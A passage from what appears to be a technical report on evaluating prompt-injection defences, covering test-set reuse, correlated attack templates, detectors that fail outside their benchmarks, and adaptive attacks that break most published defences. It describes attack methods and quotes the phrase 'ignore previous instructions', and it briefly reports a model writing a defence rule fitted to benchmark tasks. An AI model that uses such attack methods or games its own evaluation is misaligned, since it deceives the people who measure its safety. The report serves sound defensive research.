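The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In practice, researchers often want to check several candidates on it. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues allows this by limiting what each check reveals. Applied to the retailer's search, their main algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

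```
budget = B
for each candidate:
    if budget is used up: stop answering
    d = ASR on the development set
    h = ASR on the held-out set
    if d and h differ by less than a slightly random threshold:
        report d
    else:
        report h + random noise
        budget = budget - 1
```

If the two scores agree, the search receives only that fact. If they disagree, it receives the held-out score with noise added, and this uses up part of the budget. The noise hides the results of individual held-out attacks, which the search would need to fit those attacks.

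The algorithm can check very many candidates as long as few of them overfit, but the proof requires far more data than any attack benchmark has. For 200 candidates, one permitted overfit, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.5 million held-out attacks. The algorithm may well work with fewer, since proofs like this are usually conservative. Small sets can also use up the overfitting budget quickly when no candidate overfits. Dwork and colleagues give 1 point as an example of a threshold, but with a true ASR of 5% and 200 attacks in each set, the two scores would differ by more than that more than half the time by chance alone.

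The retailer could instead evaluate the whole procedure for choosing a defence. The preprint *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. SIREN takes a shortlist that the search can no longer change and a separate pool of cases. It repeatedly splits the pool in half, uses one half to weight the candidates by score, and measures them on the other half. The average over splits estimates how well the selection rule performs on new cases.

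On two subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the best candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value. Part of that gap comes from the reference, which favours SIREN because both average over the shortlist in the same way. The gap still affected decisions. When random search had tuned the prompts for mathematics, the best candidate's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

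### Two hundred attacks from five templates

All the formulas so far assume that attacks succeed or fail independently, but attacks built on the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases from the same template. Suppose the retailer's 200 attacks come from 5 templates with 40 cases each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so the test is about as informative as roughly 10 independent attacks (200/20.5). A measured ASR of 10% would have a 95% interval of 7% to 15% if all 200 attacks were independent, but with 10 effective attacks the interval is about 2% to 40%.

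Adding cases to the same templates barely raises the number of effective attacks, which can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. Even 80 cases per template would still give only about 10 effective attacks. Spreading the 200 cases across 50 templates, with 4 cases each, would give 80. The 144 pairs in AgentDojo's banking suite, 16 for each attacker goal, would count as about 17 effective attacks if outcomes for the same goal had a correlation of 0.5.

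Shared templates also make lucky winners much more common. Suppose each candidate is vulnerable to 30% of the templates an attacker might use, and a template either always works against it or never does. A candidate then has a 17% chance of being safe against all five templates in the set. Among 200 such candidates, about 34 would score a perfect 0 out of 200, even though their true ASR is 30%. The rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.5%. ρ can't be estimated from results that are all the same, so the scores wouldn't show that this limit is too low.

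#### Splitting by family

If the retailer sets aside 40 of these 200 attacks at random, the held-out set will almost certainly contain all five templates. It can expose a candidate that was lucky on particular cases, but a candidate that only recognises the templates will pass. The retailer should therefore assign whole templates to either the development set or the held-out set. When several templates use the same method, such as pretending that the user's task is finished, the retailer should keep that whole attack family in one set.

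Attack templates held out for testing can be near-copies of those used in development. *CounterSteer*, which defends a model by editing its internal activations, split its attack templates between development and testing on two sets of web pages. It later found that 12 of the 52 test cases in one set differed from a development template only in letter case or a single space. It kept those cases and disclosed the overlap, because removing them after seeing the results would have changed a test fixed in advance. On one model, the defence let through none of the 12 near-copies and 1 of the other 40 cases, so the overlap made no visible difference. Converting the templates to lower case and removing extra spaces before splitting them would have caught the duplicates.

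With only five templates, a held-out set of one or two is a weak test. The retailer could run the search five times, leaving out a different template each time, and average the five held-out scores. Each run may choose a different defence, so the average measures the search procedure rather than any one defence. Even a proper split by family covers only the attack families someone has collected, and an attacker who adapts can use others.

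### A winner that failed its held-out test

The defence in *CounterSteer* subtracts a fixed vector from the model's activations wherever the model reads a tool's output. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the search covered at least 16 vectors, 16 strengths and 20 combinations or variants. One variant, which added a component to the existing version, did better than that version throughout development but worse on held-out attacks.

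The researcher had decided in advance to give the challenger one held-out test, with no reruns. In the table, "changed details" means the attacker alters part of a legitimate action, such as an account number. "Hijacked tool" means the agent takes a different action altogether.

| Test | Challenger | Existing version |
|---|---|---|
| Development: changed details, web pages | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| Development: AgentDojo | 3.4% | 6.8% |
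| Development: cases broken by trying many attack wordings | 11 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Held-out: changed details, web pages | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Held-out: hijacked tool, tool logs | 3.1% | 0% |
| Held-out: hijacked tool, web pages | 4.2% | 0% |

The researcher tested the challenger on four held-out sets and rejected it. The paper quotes results for three of them, and the challenger did worse on all three. He attributes its success in development to selection on the same distribution of attacks used for tuning.

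The held-out test had only 24 cases in each web-page set, fewer than planned, so the challenger's 16.7% and the existing version's 4.2% are 4 successful attacks and 1. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, treating the two sets of results as independent. In a separate run on all 52 cases, the existing version had an ASR of 13.5%, close to the challenger's 16.7%. The test therefore gives little reason to think the challenger is worse, but good reason to doubt that it halves the ASR, which was the case for adopting it. The web-page tests also used new templates, so the reversal may reflect a change in the attacks as well as luck in selection.

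Requiring a statistically significant result during development would not have prevented the mistake. When the researcher tried 24 attack wordings on each of 18 cases, the challenger cut the share of successful attempts from 30.3% to 14.1%, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹². The test must have counted the 432 attempts as independent evidence, because a sign test on 18 cases can't give a p-value below about 4 in a million, even if every case favours the same version.

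### Why did reusing test sets do so little harm elsewhere?

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, and this seems to have done little damage. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for a heavily used image benchmark. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models, but less for newer ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found much the same on a larger benchmark. The ranking of models barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

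Prediction contests run by the company Kaggle provide a second test. Entrants see their scores on a public test set and can adjust their models, but a private set decides the winner. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited these contests as clear evidence of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues later examined about a hundred of them and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this result surprising and adds that public scores predicted the private rankings remarkably well.

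Automated tuning gives a similar but weaker result. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) checked whether searches ended with a worse setting than one they had already found, and reported that about 60% did not.

This evidence shows that a search can reuse a test set many times without serious overfitting. That applies to defences only under conditions that small attack sets mostly don't meet.

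The first is size. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* puts the typical machine-learning test set at 10,000 items or more. For 200 candidates fixed in advance, the margin of error is 2 percentage points with 10,000 independent items and 15 points with 200. If the 200 attacks share templates and amount to only about 10 independent ones, the same formula gives 67 points. That figure is only a rough guide, but a margin that wide clearly offers no protection against overfitting.

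*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites a theoretical result that it is harder to overfit a test by reusing it when the test has many classes. An attack either succeeds or fails, so a prompt-injection benchmark may have less of this protection than an image classification test with hundreds of labels.

Similarity between candidates may reduce overfitting in defence searches. When candidates make nearly the same mistakes, testing 200 of them gives far fewer than 200 independent chances of a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this as an explanation for the mild overfitting on public benchmarks. Many defence searches make small edits to one harness, so their candidates should be similar too. Hu and Tang's rewritten instructions resembled one another more than they resembled the version they were meant to replace, yet with 16 questions the scores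 were still 13 to 20 points too high. A search that writes whole new programs would probably produce more varied candidates.

A Kaggle entrant also gets less feedback, usually a single score for each submission. The model writing new defences often reads the text of every attack that succeeded and can write a rule for that text, as the model behind Enmo Safety did when it wrote a clause for "benchmark tool-use tasks".

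The image and Kaggle studies are mainly evidence that model rankings are reliable. A retailer can use a reliable ranking to choose between two defences, but needs the actual ASR to decide whether a defence is safe enough. If every candidate's ASR rose by 8 points on fresh attacks, the ranking would stay the same, but a defence measured at 1% would let through 9% of attacks, nine times as many as expected.

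## Do the chosen defences stop kinds of attack they were not chosen on?

Sometimes they do, but success against one kind of attack poorly predicts success against another. Several widely used detectors catch most attacks of a familiar kind but almost none of an unfamiliar kind. A few do well on benchmarks that share no data with their training sets.

Most of this evidence comes from detectors and fine-tuned models that people built by hand, not from defences selected by an automated search. It still applies to automated searches, because a search that can switch filters on and off would select among the same detectors using the same benchmark scores.

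### What fine-tuned defences react to

Developers train many defences on examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. The published attack examples tend to come late in the prompt and to use phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so a model can do well in training by reacting to position or vocabulary. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* tests for this with inputs that contain no attack, so every refusal is a mistake.

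The study tested two fine-tuning methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral. Both train a model to follow the part of the prompt marked as instructions and ignore commands in the part marked as data. In the position test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, and any response without an extractable answer counted as a refusal. The table gives refusal rates for MMLU questions.

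| Model and defence | Question asked first | Question asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are weaker evidence than they look because those prompts put the second question in the data field, where both methods train the model not to follow instructions. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the instruction field, and the gap is still very large.

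The main comparison gave the undefended models one question at a time, so it doesn't show whether they would also skip the second of two. A follow-up with five questions per prompt partly addresses this. Undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question onwards. A customer who asks the retailer's assistant about returns and delivery in one message might get an answer about only one of them.

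To test for trigger words, the researchers used 113 harmless prompts from the NotInject set, each containing three words common in attacks. They ran five injection detectors on these prompts, on ordinary harmless prompts, and on the NotInject prompts with the trigger words removed. The figures are the shares of prompts flagged as attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
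|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's headline claim, that a trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, comes from comparing the first two columns. Those columns contain different prompts, so the trigger words may not explain the whole difference. The last two columns are a better test. Removing the trigger words lowered ProtectAI's false refusal rate by 30 percentage points but LakeraGuard's by only 11, so something else about the prompts caused most of LakeraGuard's false refusals. The paper also reports, without giving figures, that inserting other technical words did not raise refusals.

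The evidence that unfamiliar topics cause failures is weaker still. The two defences lowered Llama 3's average accuracy on three exams from 31.6% to 12.8% and 22.4%, and Mistral's from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%. The researchers attribute this to exam subjects missing from the defences' training data, but they did not test familiar subjects for comparison, so the defences could lower accuracy on those too. Three of the four averages with a defence are also within 0.1 percentage points of the results of the two-question test, so those three may only reflect skipped second questions.

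A detector that relies on surface cues will also miss attacks that lack them. Biswas (2026) tested this in the preprint *Confidently Wrong*, using planted instructions that contain nothing harmful, such as a request to change the language or format of the answer. ProtectAI v2, which scores how likely a text is to be an attack from 0 to 1, gave these instructions an average of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside a document.

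Length did not cause the drop, since the average score was 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding but 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary prose. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions close to zero in every setting. In a RAG system, a planted instruction always arrives inside a document, where ProtectAI v2 gave it the lowest scores.

### When a detector's training data includes its benchmark

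*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026, preprint) examined how well benchmark scores predict a detector's performance inside an agent. An earlier comparison of nine open detectors had used emails and tables from BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

These included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from its test half, so PIGuard's developers had followed normal practice. When Liu tested only on unseen attacks, PIGuard's detection rate fell from 97.9% to 95.1%, with 1% of harmless inputs flagged, so memorised attack texts can't explain the high score.

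Liu attributes this to both halves coming from the same source and appearing in the same kinds of document. The training data also included 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. Liu does not mention removing these from the test, so PIGuard may have had an advantage in recognising harmless text too.

To test detectors elsewhere, Liu needed tool outputs that were certainly harmless. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the outputs. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. The same method worked on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. There, Liu hid attacks in product names.

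The table shows eight of the 15 detectors. The first three columns give the share of attacks caught when each detector flags 1% of harmless inputs on that benchmark. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks with at least one false alarm at the detector's default setting.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
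| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 53.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |

The detector that did best on BIPIA, and so would be chosen on that benchmark, was PIGuard. It missed 4.9% of attacks there and 97.9% on AgentDojo. If missed attacks are used as a proxy for successful ones, this is overfitting of 93 percentage points. The BIPIA test used 2,435 attacks, so chance can explain almost none of the gap. *PIArena* also found PIGuard weak outside BIPIA, on questions about research papers.

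The 2.1% depends on the strict limit on false alarms. At its default setting, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. It would be useful to an operator who could accept that many false alarms, but few could, because an AgentDojo task involves about 3.5 tool outputs on average and one false alarm can stop the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the benchmark's clean outputs, including the message "Password updated," and would have blocked 59.8% of tasks.

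Even a 1% rate would be too high for many RAG systems, since about 5% of questions that use five passages would lose at least one.

Detectors' rankings on false alarms carried over between benchmarks much better than their rankings on detection. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, it was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for detection. Between AgentDojo and BIPIA, it was 0.01 for detection. An operator can therefore learn a good deal about false alarms from another agent benchmark, but not from ordinary prose. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

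Formatting caused many of these false alarms. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed. Stripping the markup from software documentation pages cut the false-alarm rate on those pages from 24.6% to 5.6%. A RAG operator can similarly clean retrieved web pages before passing them to a detector. However, even with the labels removed, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks when false alarms were held at 1%.

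#### Does familiarity with the attack text help?

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu hid in τ-bench product names, though only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying these attacks and 55.8% of those carrying the other nine. All the outputs had the same form, so the comparison isolates the effect of having trained on the attack text. That training seems to have given no advantage, but nine unfamiliar attacks are too few to rule out a modest one.

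Liu concludes from this that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs, which led both agent benchmarks, fits this explanation well. Its developers trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu checked the training sources that seemed most likely to contain the benchmarks' attacks and found none of them there.

Other detectors fit this pattern less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, although its documentation mentions no such training. The form of the training inputs is therefore probably one factor among several. Liu could check the training data only for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, because the other detectors' developers published too little about theirs.

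### Leaving out a dataset or a family

Evaluators can look for this problem before anyone relies on a defence. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train a detector on all their datasets except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Leave-one-family-out testing does the same with attack families.

Testing on a new dataset and leaving out one attack family reveal different faults. A new dataset changes the harmless text as well as the attacks, so it can expose a detector that has learned to recognise where a text came from. Biswas found this problem in a detector trained on standalone prompts and discarded it. The detector flagged nearly every document from outside its training data, harmless or not. A test that leaves out one attack family but keeps the same harmless text measures only the effect of the unfamiliar attacks.

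The most informative comparison runs the same test cases on two versions of a detector, one trained on that family of attacks and one not. If the first version catches 90% of fake-completion attacks and the second catches 40%, with each flagging 1% of harmless texts, the 50-point drop is due to the lack of familiarity. Most published comparisons instead test a detector on one familiar family and a different, unfamiliar one. The same drop is then weaker evidence, because the second family may be harder to detect.

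The attack families left out for testing must also differ enough from the rest. Training a detector on the escape-characters, context-ignoring and fake-completion templates already covers every part of the combined attack, so leaving out only the combined attack would be an easy test.

According to Liu, Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applied leave-one-dataset-out testing to 18 datasets. Fomin trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The probes had a lower AUROC on datasets left out of training than on new cases from the datasets used in training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Biswas describes recent work on benchmark reliability that found this difference to be several points and many of the features classifiers use to be shortcuts tied to particular datasets.

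Two defences with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of attacks when few false alarms are allowed, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. On AgentDojo, Liu measured an AUROC of 0.83 for PIGuard and 0.90 for a general-purpose language model acting as judge. When each was set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks and the judge caught 57.4%.

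### How much detection is lost on unfamiliar attacks?

Operators normally set a detector's threshold once and keep it. Biswas did the same with three detectors, choosing thresholds at which each flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts and then applying them to documents from BIPIA. The table covers planted instructions that try to change the form of the answer, for example by having the model reply in emoji or in code. The last column shows the results when Biswas reset each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless documents.

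| Detector | Familiar prompts, attacks caught | Documents, attacks caught | Documents, harmless flagged | Documents, attacks caught after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 45.2% | 30.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 46.8% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 16.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

With the original threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged a larger share of the harmless documents than of the attacks, so it was no better than choosing documents at random, even though it seems to lose only about 15 points. The reset threshold gives a fairer comparison at the same false-alarm rate, and with it all three detectors missed nearly all the attacks.

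The larger Prompt Guard 2 model appeared to do better on another kind of attack, scams and misinformation planted in documents. With the original threshold, it caught 78.3% of these attacks, compared with 46.8% of attacks in the familiar prompts. With the reset threshold, it caught 31.7% of the planted scams and misinformation. Studies that report detection rates on new attacks therefore need to report the matching false-alarm rates too, because a detector that catches more attacks may also be flagging more harmless text.

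These results come from 60 attacks of one kind and 150 of the other, all taken from BIPIA and placed at the end of the document. The inputs were short, with a median of 19 tokens, whereas a RAG passage may run to several hundred. The detectors already missed more than half of the attacks on familiar prompts, which means that much of their weakness is not due to the change of attack.

#### Confidence in the misses

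Some operators send uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. This helps only if the detector gives missed attacks a borderline score. Biswas defined a measure called severity:

severity = average of (1 − attack score) over the missed attacks

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with enough misses to measure, but the thresholds largely guarantee such high values. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so every miss scored below 0.004 and severity had to exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average score on missed attacks was lower still, between about 0.001 and 0.007. The results with the reset thresholds are stronger evidence that a second check on borderline cases would not help much. Many harmless documents scored as high as the attacks, so a rule that sent the attacks for review would also send many harmless documents.

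Calibration error, a common check of confidence scores, can hide the problem. It measures the average gap between a detector's scores and the share of texts at each score that are attacks. In a well-calibrated detector, for example, about 5% of the texts scored at 0.05 are attacks. On the scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of only 0.062. But the set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored every text zero would have had an error of 0.072 (60/838). On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907.

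The missed attacks were not unusually weak. Biswas ran the planted instructions on a 7-billion-parameter model with no other defence, and 41% succeeded. The rate was 44% for the instructions that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed and 37% for those it caught, a difference that chance could explain.

#### Four tests of the same detectors

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections and tested them on four sets. The first set holds new prompts from the same collections. Of the other three, one combines harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones, another combines injections with harmless prompts full of trigger words, and the last is a standard injection benchmark. The table gives the share of attacks caught when at most 1% of harmless prompts are flagged, averaged over three training runs.

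| Detector | Familiar collections | Harmful requests | Injections and trigger words | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned language model) | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned language model) | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Classifier based on text meaning | 50.8% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |

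Every detector did worse on every unfamiliar set. But the familiar test has only 40 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit allows no false alarms and the result depends on the highest-scoring harmless prompt. On average, about 2.4% of new harmless prompts would exceed that score, so the figures in the first column are slightly too high. The decline is still large with a 5% limit, with DeBERTa falling from 94.5% on the familiar set to between 29.3% and 60.0% on the others.

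The comparison can't show how much of the decline comes from unfamiliarity, because some sets may be harder than others. ProtectAI v2, which Akinrele and Gowda did not retrain, caught 33.3% of the standard injections with false alarms limited to 5%. That was slightly more than any of their own detectors caught, so the standard set may be hard for all detectors. ProtectAI v2 caught 0.3% of the injections in the trigger-word set.

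A search that selected on familiar data would have kept a change that made the word-count classifier much worse on the trigger-word set. Akinrele and Gowda added indicators for phrases typical of attacks, such as commands to disregard earlier rules. On familiar data, the share of attacks caught with the 1% limit rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.3%. On the trigger-word set, detection fell from 23.2% to 1.1%, because the harmless prompts contained the same phrases.

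Hand-written rules helped in a different combination, in which the researchers combined RoBERTa's score with a detailed set of rules about attempts to override instructions. Detection rose from 11.1% to 27.9% on the trigger-word set and by about two points on the other unfamiliar sets. The benefit of a component therefore depends on the other components it is combined with, as well as on the attacks in the test.

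#### Harmless text from new sources

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026, *IEEE Access*) measured how detectors classify harmless text when its source or subject changes. One detector had an F1 above 98% on held-out cases from familiar data but flagged about a third of harmless, security-related texts from public collections. These texts are deliberately difficult, so the figure does not estimate the false-alarm rate in everyday use.

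A different threshold could not fix this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three kinds of detector, with five training runs for each architecture, and none kept F1 at 95% or more while flagging at most 10% of the difficult harmless texts. The lowest achievable false-alarm rates on the public texts averaged between 22.6% and 27.7%. The threshold that worked best on validation data also varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.904 across training runs of one DeBERTa detector.

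The researchers then added attack-like harmless texts to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on their own curated examples, but most false alarms on the public texts remained. The detectors had overfitted the harmless cases, and adding more curated examples did not close the gap. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on public texts would help. The retailer should therefore take its difficult harmless cases from its own manuals and forum.

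Changing the subject of the text affected the detectors differently. DistilBERT, a small language model, caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% in text about code. A word-count classifier caught as many attacks as usual in legal text but wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal passages. A single score averaged over subjects would have hidden both failures.

### Where detection did carry over

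In Liu's tests, the detector Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and came third on BIPIA. Selecting a detector on AgentDojo would therefore have given a good choice for τ-bench, even though the two benchmarks have different authors, tools and attack texts. Wolf Defender and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 also caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark, with almost no false alarms.

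Liu also tested the detectors on five more AgentDojo attack templates. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of attacks with the original three templates and 87.9% with the new ones. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% and 78.8%, and Wolf Defender caught 73.8% and 83.9%. These results look like strong evidence that the detectors generalise.

But the new templates are similar to the old ones. Two of the five are variants of a template in the original set, and all five place attacks in the same tool outputs. AgentDojo's attacks are also explicit instructions to the model, which Liu notes resemble the direct prompt injections in older training sets. Wolf Defender caught 3.5% of the attacks in BIPIA's emails, tables and code.

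Jailbreak prompts, in which a user tries to get a model to break its rules, give a similar result. In Biswas's test, ProtectAI v2 caught 86.4% of jailbreaks and flagged 1.3% of harmless prompts, with its threshold set on other prompts. The jailbreaks came from a separate dataset, but Biswas regards them as close to what the detectors were built to catch. The shopping-assistant guard from Yin and colleagues also did well on new products when the attack methods were not new.

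Better evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which could not have been trained on AgentDojo because its training data ends six months before the benchmark's release. Liu prompted it to judge whether each tool output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 55.3% of AgentDojo attacks and 78.3% of τ-bench attacks. The AgentDojo figure is imprecise (95% interval 27% to 75%) because the threshold depends on a few high-scoring harmless outputs.

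The same judge caught only 8.3% of the attacks in BIPIA. Many BIPIA attacks change how the model answers the user's question or add an unrelated harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, no detector or judge caught more than 39% of the unrelated tasks. A second judge, Qwen2.5 7B, caught 61% to 69% of the code attacks but 1% of the attacks that change the answer.

The judges' instructions may be partly responsible, since the judges were asked about unrequested actions and tasks. EvoSafeHarness's winning programs also mostly checked actions, and their protection held up when the agent's tasks and tools changed. For the retailer's assistant, which only writes answers, the judge would need to check whether a passage tries to control the reply. Liu did not measure how many more false alarms this check would cause.

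## What happens when the attacker adapts to the chosen defence?

The unfamiliar attacks in the tests described so far were not written to beat the defence being tested. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees whether it works and revises it. Most published defences do much worse against adaptive attackers, including several that had stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set.

### Choosing against the worst attack

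When attacks change over time regardless of the defence, the retailer will face the same new attacks whichever defence it picks, so it can prepare by collecting a more varied list of attacks. This doesn't work against an adaptive attacker, whose attacks depend on the defence the retailer picks.

A search over a fixed list of n attacks looks for the defence d with the lowest average:

fixed ASR(d) = (1/n) × Σ s(d, aᵢ)

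Here s(d, aᵢ) is 1 if attack i succeeds against d and 0 if it fails. If the attacker instead has a query budget of B tries at each of n cases, the search should minimise

adaptive ASR(d, B) = (1/n) × Σ max(s(d, aᵢ₁), …, s(d, aᵢB))

The attacker gets B tries at each case and chooses each one after seeing how the earlier ones did against d. It wins the case if any try succeeds. A test includes only the attacks its own attacker finds, so a better attacker with the same budget could win more cases.

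The two measures can rank defences differently. Suppose a keyword filter lets through 2% of the attacks in the retailer's list, and a rule against links to outside websites lets through 5%. A search that tests defences on this list would select the keyword filter. But if an attacker with 20 tries can beat the filter in 90% of cases and the link rule in 8%, the link rule is the better choice.

Extra tries help even an attacker who learns nothing from them. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in B tries is 1 − (1 − p)^B. With p at 1%, that chance is 78% after 150 tries. Real cases vary in difficulty, so success usually grows more slowly than this formula gives. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, preprint) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5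 as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With p at 4.7%, the formula would give 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred.

A defence can therefore halve the success rate of single attempts and still lose most cases, as the challenger in *CounterSteer* did, losing 11 of 18.

Searches use fixed lists partly because they require fewer queries. Testing 200 candidates on 100 cases, with 150 tries per case, would take up to 3 million queries, while testing them on a list of 200 attacks would take 40,000.

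### Twelve defences under strong attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. It attacked each defence with whichever method seemed most likely to beat it. In one method, a language model rewrote earlier attempts using their scores. Another used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model itself, with 32 sessions of five tries for each case.

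| Defence | How it works | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate trusted from untrusted | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tunes the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tunes the model | 96% |
| ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Detect attacks | above 90% |
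| PIGuard | Detects attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret phrase | above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had 2%. Of the twelve defences, RPO is the closest to one chosen by automated search, because its developers generated attacks and used an optimiser to find the prompt that best resisted them. However, RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

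These tests gave the attackers a lot of help. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the method section of each defence's paper, and the search attacker saw each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so the results provide little evidence of how much work a real attacker would need to do.

More than 500 people took part in their contest for human attackers, and together they beat every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, they succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the automated search. But with MELON in place, the share of submissions that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. On GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, it rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Each of these four rates comes from one pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal. MELON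 made Gemini much harder to attack, even though it failed the worst-case test overall.

### Attackers who know less

*AutoDojo* uses a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running and sees only how many times an injection succeeds. The same injection also has to work across several user requests, since a real attacker can't tell what users will ask. In each of a small, fixed number of rounds, the attacker uses an offline language model to guess the type of defence from the success counts and rewrite the injection.

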